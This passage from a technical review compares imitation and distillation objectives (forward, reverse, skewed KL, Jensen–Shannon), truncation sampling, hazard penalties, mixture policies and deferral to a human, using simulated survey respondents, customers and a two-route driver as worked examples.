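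| Model | Base version | Assistant version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.263 | 0.458 |
| Olmo 3, 7 billion parameters | 0.248 | 0.372 |
| Olmo 3, 32 billion parameters | 0.274 | 0.427 |

The base models were closer to people, but not by much in absolute terms, since giving all answers equal probability scores 0.271. They reduced the differences between groups to about 70% of their real size, while the assistants roughly doubled them. Exaggerating a group's typical views also loses a minority, the members who don't share those views.

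Other studies disagree about whether models exaggerate or flatten group differences. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) found significant stereotyping for most combinations of question and group. *Necessary for What?* (2026) reports flattening and suggests it may be worse for small groups and for people who belong to several groups at once, though the surveys it used can't show this well.

The evidence on spread is also mixed. In *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026), tuned models' answers to descriptions of hypothetical people and situations varied less than human answers. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) tested whether a model could predict which questions would produce the most varied answers. For 12 questions with the same five-point scale, the correlation between the model's ranking and the real one was only 0.03. For 21 questions, it was 0.66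 after adjusting for the average answer.

### Simulated customers and drivers

Surveys don't show what happens when an imitator loses the tendency to refuse. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) compared simulated customers with real ones in 2,790 conversations between a matchmaking service's sales bot and its customers. A language model read the real conversation up to some point and wrote the customer's next message. A second model classified the real and simulated messages.

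Among customers who never paid, real ones resisted the sale in 25.1% of their messages, but simulated ones did so in only 13.5%. After a sales pitch, simulated customers weighed up the offer 75% of the time, compared with 45% for real customers. A company that tested its bot on simulated customers would overestimate how well pressure works.

Chen then told the simulator that it could be uninterested or impatient. This cut its average error to a fifth of what it had been. But the simulator became too reluctant when playing people who went on to buy, and the difference in error between buyers and non-buyers fell only from 0.38 to 0.34 standard deviations. Matching an average has the same weakness, since a simulator can refuse the right amount overall while playing the wrong people as reluctant.

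Nobody had trained this simulator on the service's customers, so the result concerns prompted assistants and doesn't compare objectives. The same is true of most of the simulators in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* by Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026). The study gave 451 people and 31 simulated users the same customer-service tasks. The simulated users were more cooperative and tended to change their approach quietly when the agent made an error, whereas people pushed back, so agents succeeded more often with simulated users. In *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026), one GPT-based simulator adjusted its pushback to the assistant's stance far less than real users did, but another GPT model and two Claude models came closer.

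Simulated drivers, which engineers use to test self-driving cars, more often learn from recordings of people. The main problem there is normal behavior in rare situations. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), a survey, reports that good demonstrations are typically unavailable for the rare cases that matter most in safety tests. It also lists mode collapse among the problems of adversarial imitation. Waymo's public driving data, for example, include very few cyclists (*TerraZero*, 2026). A simulator could reproduce these data closely yet learn little about how people drive near a bicycle.

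Engineers can add the rare events to what the simulator must match. According to *A Generative AI Agent to Emulate Interactive Human-driven Vehicles for Automated Driving* (2026), the NeuralNDE system models dangerous events and adjusts their frequency to match real-world statistics. This resembles adding crashes to the moment class. It corrects how often crashes happen but, as with Chen's customers, doesn't ensure that they happen in the right circumstances.

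### When minority behavior is better dropped

Some minority behavior is a mistake or an attempt to do harm, and an imitator may be safer without it. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that a distributionally pluralistic model often gives a common answer even if it is harmful. They suggest limiting the model to a range of reasonable answers and consider randomness unwelcome where a model's behavior needs tight control.

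A poor match to human behavior can be what a developer wants. The best models in SimBench did very badly on questionnaires about Machiavellianism and conspiracy theories, often worse than if they had assigned equal probability to every answer. Hu and colleagues see this as a failure, since a social scientist who simulates a population needs to include its manipulative members. But for an assistant with access to someone's bank account, failing to imitate those people is probably an improvement.

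The choice of population raises a similar problem, because a model could match the wrong population perfectly and have zero divergence from it. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) discusses whether a model should match the world's users, a local community or a group of experts, and warns that existing distributions may reflect inequality and change over time.

No f-divergence can separate the minority behavior worth keeping from the rest, because it depends only on how likely each act is under the two policies. If "reports a fault" and "hides a fault" swapped probabilities in both policies, the divergence would not change. If a driver slips with 10% probability at each of 100 steps, an imitator that never slips has a reverse KL of 10.5 nats. An imitator that never asks for help has the same reverse KL if the person it copies asks with 10% probability at each step. The first imitator is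 probably safer than the person it copies, and the second is probably more dangerous. Rarity doesn't identify the behavior worth keeping either, because a person may report faults 1% of the time and hide them 1% of the time.

Moment matching can treat the two acts differently, but only if the designer has decided which one matters. Even then, an ordinary moment gap penalizes an imitator for hiding faults less often than people do. Leaving the function that measures fault-hiding out of F removes this penalty, but it also lets the imitator hide faults more often. A designer who wants less fault-hiding needs a penalty that applies only when the imitator does it more often than people do. Ke and colleagues suggest something similar for known constraints, such as a penalty for hitting obstacles.

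Such a penalty needs a description of the bad behavior, and describing the act alone may not be enough. Braking hard on a motorway is dangerous if the road is clear but may save a life if a child has run onto it. A recording that leaves out what the driver saw looks the same in both cases.

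## Objectives and corrections that trade off the two errors

Developers can penalize known hazards to keep the coverage of forward KL while reducing actions the human would not take. They can also choose an objective between the two KLs, filter the imitator's actions as it samples them, use a richer policy class, or hand some decisions to a person.

### Comparing each policy with a mixture

The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares the human and the imitator with their average, m = (p + q)/2:

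JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m)

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is the average of the KL divergences from the human's policy and the imitator's policy to m, the equal mixture of the two. Neither policy can give an act more than twice the probability that m gives it, so the divergence never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. *f-Divergence Minimization for Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (2023) proposed this divergence for language models as an alternative to forward and reverse KL.

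*Skewed KL* makes a smaller change. It mixes a small share α of one policy into the other before comparing them:

skewed forward KL = KL(p ‖ αp + (1 − α)q)

skewed reverse KL = KL(q ‖ (1 − α)p + αq)

The ratio inside the logarithm can't exceed 1/α, so neither divergence can exceed −ln α, which is 2.3 nats for α = 0.1. These objectives give the following scores, in nats, to the wide and narrow bell curves fitted to the two-route driver:

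| Objective | Wide curve, centered on the tree | Narrow curve, on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 1.11 | 35.3 |
| Skewed forward KL, α = 0.01 | 1.09 | 1.96 |
| Skewed forward KL, α = 0.1 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| Skewed reverse KL, α = 0.1 | 1.09 | 0.60 |
| Reverse KL | 5.76 | 0.69 |

Under plain forward KL, each of the driver's left-hand passes adds about 72 nats to the narrow curve's score. With α = 0.1, each adds 2.3, and the narrow curve scores better than any curve centered on the tree. With α = 0.01, each adds 4.6, and the wide curve again scores better. So α, which developers usually tune for other reasons, determines whether the chosen imitator crashes in a quarter of its passes or almost never.

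Jensen–Shannon is no more dependable. If the driver's standard deviation on each route were 1 meter instead of half a meter, the wide curve that fits best under forward KL would have a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.13, and the narrow curve 0.22. The wide curve would rank ahead even though it would hit the tree in 25% of its passes, 11 times as often as the driver would.

The *alpha family* connects the two KLs continuously. Its parameter is usually called α, but here it is t, to keep it apart from the skew. *Geometric Self-Distillation for Reasoning Generalization* (2026) gives the formula

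D_t(p‖q) = 4/(1 − t²) × (1 − Σ p^((1−t)/2) q^((1+t)/2))

for t between −1 and 1. It approaches forward KL as t approaches −1 and reverse KL as t approaches 1, and at t = 0 it is twice the squared Hellinger distance. One might expect the best imitator to change gradually too, but for this driver it jumps. Below t ≈ −0.16 the best bell curve is a wide one centered on the tree, and above it the best is a narrow one on a single route. No value of t selects a compromise, because a curve partway between them fits the driver worse than either.

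Shin, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *AMiD*, instead vary the kind of average taken of the human and imitator policies. Skewed KL uses the arithmetic mean, which gives some probability to every human act the imitator drops. A geometric mean is zero wherever either policy is zero, so forward KL to that mean still penalizes dropped acts without limit. When they fitted a student with one peak to a target with two, moving from the arithmetic toward the geometric mean made the student cover more of the target.

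The cap reduces safety because it limits the penalty for acts the human never takes. If an imitator spends 5% of its time on such acts and otherwise matches her, its reverse KL is infinite but its skewed reverse KL is only 0.071 nats. Even a limit of 0.01 nats on skewed reverse KL allows such acts in about 0.7% of cases.

### What skewing does in training

*SelecTKD* proves that both skewed KLs have the same minimum as the plain ones, q = p, if the student can match its teacher. In that case, skewing affects only how training reaches the minimum. *DistiLLM* (Ko, Kim and colleagues, 2024) introduced skewing to distillation partly to make training more stable. The slope of forward KL with respect to q is −p/q, whose size grows without limit as q approaches zero. Skewing limits that size to (1 − α)/α, or 9 for α = 0.1.

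That argument is weaker for models that compute probabilities from logits, because forward KL's push on a logit, p − q, is never more than 1. Skewing caps the penalty for a dropped behavior, but it also slows the behavior's recovery because it can make this push very small. For the imitator that goes right 0.1% of the time when the human does so half the time, α = 0.1 reduces the push from 0.499 to 0.008, about the same as under reverse KL.

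Skewing still helped in practice. With a small GPT-2 student and a larger GPT-2 teacher, Ko, Kim and colleagues measured how much the student's answers overlapped with reference answers. On their main test set, forward KL scored 23.5, reverse KL 23.8, a weighted Jensen–Shannon divergence 24.3, skewed forward KL 24.8 and skewed reverse KL 25.2. The best α was 0.1, and larger values hurt skewed reverse KL most. Overlap with one reference answer can't show whether the student kept the teacher's less common answers.

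### Weighted sums and adaptive mixtures

A weighted sum, w KL(p‖q) + (1 − w) KL(q‖p), penalizes both errors without a cap. The wide curve scores better than the narrow one whenever forward KL has a weight above about 13%, because the narrow curve's forward KL, 35.3, is far larger than the other scores. The sum can also fail to rank the options. In the three-way choice that Ke and colleagues constructed, every weighted sum is infinite for all three policies, because the constant policies have infinite forward KL and the mixture has infinite reverse KL.

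Language models give every token some probability, so the sum stays finite. In *Decoupling KL and Trajectories*, Zhao, Xin and colleagues (2026) trained a 0.6-billion-parameter student on mathematics with two larger teachers. Average accuracy was 2.45 points higher with reverse KL than with forward KL. The advantage disappeared when the student had several attempts and needed only one correct answer, and after training on long answers forward KL was ahead. Reverse KL also drove the student's entropy close to zero and made its answers much longer. Mixtures with a large forward-KL weight prevented both problems with little or no loss of accuracy, but mixtures that were mostly reverse KL remained unstable.

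The lost variety mattered during later reinforcement learning, which can only reward solutions that the student still tries. One student trained with reverse KL started reinforcement learning at about 45% accuracy on a standard benchmark and fell to about 36%, while its forward-KL counterpart started at about 40% and rose to 45%.

*DistiLLM-2* (Ko, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies each divergence to different text. It uses skewed forward KL on the teacher's answers, to raise the probability of what the teacher writes, and skewed reverse KL on the student's answers, to lower the probability of what the teacher wouldn't write. The earlier *DistiLLM* had found no gain from mixing the two on the same answers. Separating them raised the average win rate of three students against a reference model from 41.6% to 43.6%. Giving the reverse term more weight as training went on, and using a larger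 α for examples where teacher and student differed more, raised it to 46.5%.

Several recent methods change the balance from token to token. *ARKD* (2026) sets it with reinforcement learning. *Distilling What Matters* (2026) switches according to whether the teacher or the student is more confident, and proves that no single skew reproduces this. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* adds forward KL where the teacher's entropy is high. This is a sensible way to keep variety if the student can express any distribution over the next token. It would work badly for a driving policy with only one peak, because the human driver is most undecided in front of the tree, which is where forward KL steers the imitator into the tree.

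Li, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Reverse KL as Adaptive Entropy Distillation*, keep only reverse KL but split it into a term for fitting the teacher and a term for the student's entropy:

KL(q‖p) = −E_q ln p − entropy(q)

If the first term has weight λ, the best unrestricted student is q ∝ p^λ, which is flatter than the teacher's distribution when λ < 1 and sharper when λ > 1. Unlike skewing, this changes the optimal student even when the student could match the teacher exactly. For example, if the teacher has one common act and one rare act that it takes once in a million times, the student takes the rare act about once in a thousand times with λ = ½ and about once in a trillion times with λ = 2.

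Any of these objectives that includes a reverse-KL term still needs the human's probabilities or an estimate of them.

### Cutting improbable acts when sampling

A developer can instead train for coverage and remove unlikely acts afterward. Language-model developers often do this by *truncation*, which sets the probability of some words to zero at each step and rescales the rest. Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, explain why it works. They treat the model's distribution as a mixture of the true one and a nearly uniform one:

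q = λp + (1 − λ) × (nearly uniform distribution)

The uniform part keeps the forward KL from becoming huge when an unexpected word appears. But when the model generates text, each word it draws from that part can lead to a context unlike any in its training data, where its next predictions are worse. Truncation is meant to recover the set of words with nonzero probability under p.

If the model fits this description, removing words below a probability threshold can work well. Suppose at most 20% of the probability is spread evenly over 50,000 words. A word that people would never write then gets at most four in a million, so any word above that level is one people might write. Common methods remove far more. *Top-p sampling* keeps the smallest set of likely words whose probabilities add up to, say, 95%. After "Donald", the language model GPT-2 gives "Trump" a probability of 96%, so top-p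 removes every other word. Hewitt and colleagues propose removing a word only if its probability is below both a fixed threshold and one that depends on the distribution's entropy. Human raters found long documents generated with this rule more plausible.

The added behavior of an imitator need not be spread so evenly. Suppose a driver and her imitator choose among four acts at each step:

| Act | Human | Imitator | Imitator, acts under 1.2% cut | Imitator, acts under 2% cut |
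|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drives on | 95% | 94% | 94.9% | 96.4% |
| Slows down | 4% | 3.5% | 3.5% | 3.6% |
| Stops to ask | 1% | 1% | 0 | 0 |
| Swerves onto the verge | 0 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 0 |

No threshold removes the swerve and keeps the request for help. A cut at 1.2% removes the request and keeps the swerve. Over 100 steps, assuming independent choices, the uncut imitator swerves at least once in 78% of drives. With a cut at 2%, it never swerves but also never asks for help, which the driver does at least once in 63% of her drives. Hewitt and colleagues score truncation by a weighted sum of the true behavior it loses and the false behavior it leaves. They note that excluding any word risks losing something people say, since a word people use can have an arbitrarily small probability.

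Truncation makes the wide bell curve a worse imitation. The curve is highest in the middle of the tree, so keeping the most likely 90% of its passes removes only those more than 5 meters from the middle and raises the crash rate from 26% to 29%. Truncation fails whenever the imitator assigns higher probability to its added behavior than to the human behavior worth keeping.

### Penalties for known hazards

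With a penalty of the kind that Ke and colleagues suggest for obstacles, a developer minimizes

forward KL + c × (imitator's probability of the hazard)

The likelihood term still needs only recordings, but the penalty needs the imitator's own probability of the hazard. That probability is easy to compute for a single action, but a long task requires trial runs or a simulator.

The penalty raises the forward KL only slightly when the policy class can nearly match the human. For example, the imitator with two humps, each with a standard deviation of 0.7 meters, hits the tree in 0.21% of its passes. With c = 100 nats, training moves each hump about 20 centimeters farther from the tree. Crashes fall to 0.08%, and the forward KL rises by 0.04 nats.

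The same method works badly when the imitator is a single bell curve of adjustable width. Moving the curve to one side would greatly increase forward KL, so the method puts less probability on the tree by widening the curve instead. With c = 10 nats, the curve stays centered on the tree and its standard deviation grows from 3 to 9 meters. The imitator then hits the tree in 9% of its passes instead of 26%, but in another 26% it is more than 10 meters away, where the driver never goes. A larger c widens the curve further.

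The penalty has moved the added behavior from the hazard it covers to places nobody thought to penalize. A developer could also penalize the ditch and the field beyond it, but the method depends on a list of hazards that covers everywhere the leftover probability can go.

### Policy classes with room for both routes

Only one of the remedies lets the imitator match the driver exactly, which is to make it a mixture of two bell curves with adjustable centers, widths and weights. It then no longer matters which of these divergences training minimizes.

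A *mixture policy* outputs the weights, centers and widths of several bell curves, picks one curve at random using the weights, and draws an action from it. Because it picks a single curve, it can jump from left to right without passing through the middle. The designer must choose the number of curves. If there are too few, one curve may have to cover two routes and the space between them.

*Flow policies*, which move a random starting point along learned velocities until it becomes an action, need no such number, and neither do diffusion policies. But if they turn noise into actions through a smooth map, they face the trade-off between steepness and crashes that Datres and colleagues proved. Suppose the noise is a single standard normal number and the action can change by at most K meters per unit of noise. Crossing the 2 meters from one side of the tree to the other then takes an interval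 of noise at least 2/K wide. If the imitator passes equally often on each side, an interval of that width has a probability of about 0.8/K. For K = 100, the imitator crashes in 0.8% of its passes. To crash as rarely as the driver, once in about 32,000 passes, it needs a K of about 25,000, whereas a map to just one of her routes needs a K of only 0.5.

Training can produce maps steep enough to succeed almost every time, as in two of the four navigation tasks Datres and colleagues tested. Training can also leave one strategy nearly unused, as in the T-block experiment, so an engineer has to count how often the trained imitator uses each strategy.

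A larger class also needs more data, though not drastically more. In the oracle bounds described earlier, squaring the number of policies at most doubles the estimation term. Enlarging the class doesn't help when the mismatch comes from missing information, as when the human saw a cyclist whom the imitator's camera doesn't show.

### Handing decisions to a person

An imitator can also leave to a person the decisions it would get wrong. Suppose it draws an act from q, carries it out with probability min(1, p/q), and otherwise asks the human to act. It then takes each act on its own with probability min(p, q), never more often than she would. The share of decisions it hands over is

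1 − Σ min(p, q) = ½ Σ |p − q|

which is half the total variation distance as defined earlier. This is also the lowest possible share if the imitator can only carry out or hand over acts drawn from q and may take none of them more often than she does. The cost in questions therefore measures how badly the imitator fits.

In the two-route example, the wide bell-curve imitator has to hand control to the driver in 64% of passes, and the narrow one in 50%. Counting the passes she takes over, no act happens more than 1.64 times as often as when she drives alone with the wide imitator, or 1.5 times with the narrow one. The handovers also restore the left route that the narrow imitator misses, since she goes left in half the passes she takes over, or a quarter of all passes.

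The imitator can ask the human fewer questions if it asks only when its proposal looks unusual. If the narrow imitator asks whenever it would pass more than 1 meter from the right-hand route, it asks in about 5% of passes. This limits added behavior, but the car still goes left in only about 2% of passes, because the imitator never proposes a left turn and so cannot detect when the human would make one.

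Both rules need an estimate of p. If the estimate is the same wide bell curve as the imitator, the ratio p/q is 1 everywhere, so the imitator never asks and keeps hitting the tree. The person's answers can improve the estimate. Ke and colleagues describe collecting an expert's actions in the situations the imitator reaches and estimating the ratio for actions alone. They found this easier than estimating it for situations and actions together.

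Time also limits deferral. Gao and colleagues point out that a robot's surroundings keep changing while it senses and computes, so an action can be out of date before the robot carries it out. A car traveling at 50 kilometers an hour covers about 14 meters for every second it waits for an answer. Deferral suits decisions that can wait, or machines that can stop safely while waiting.
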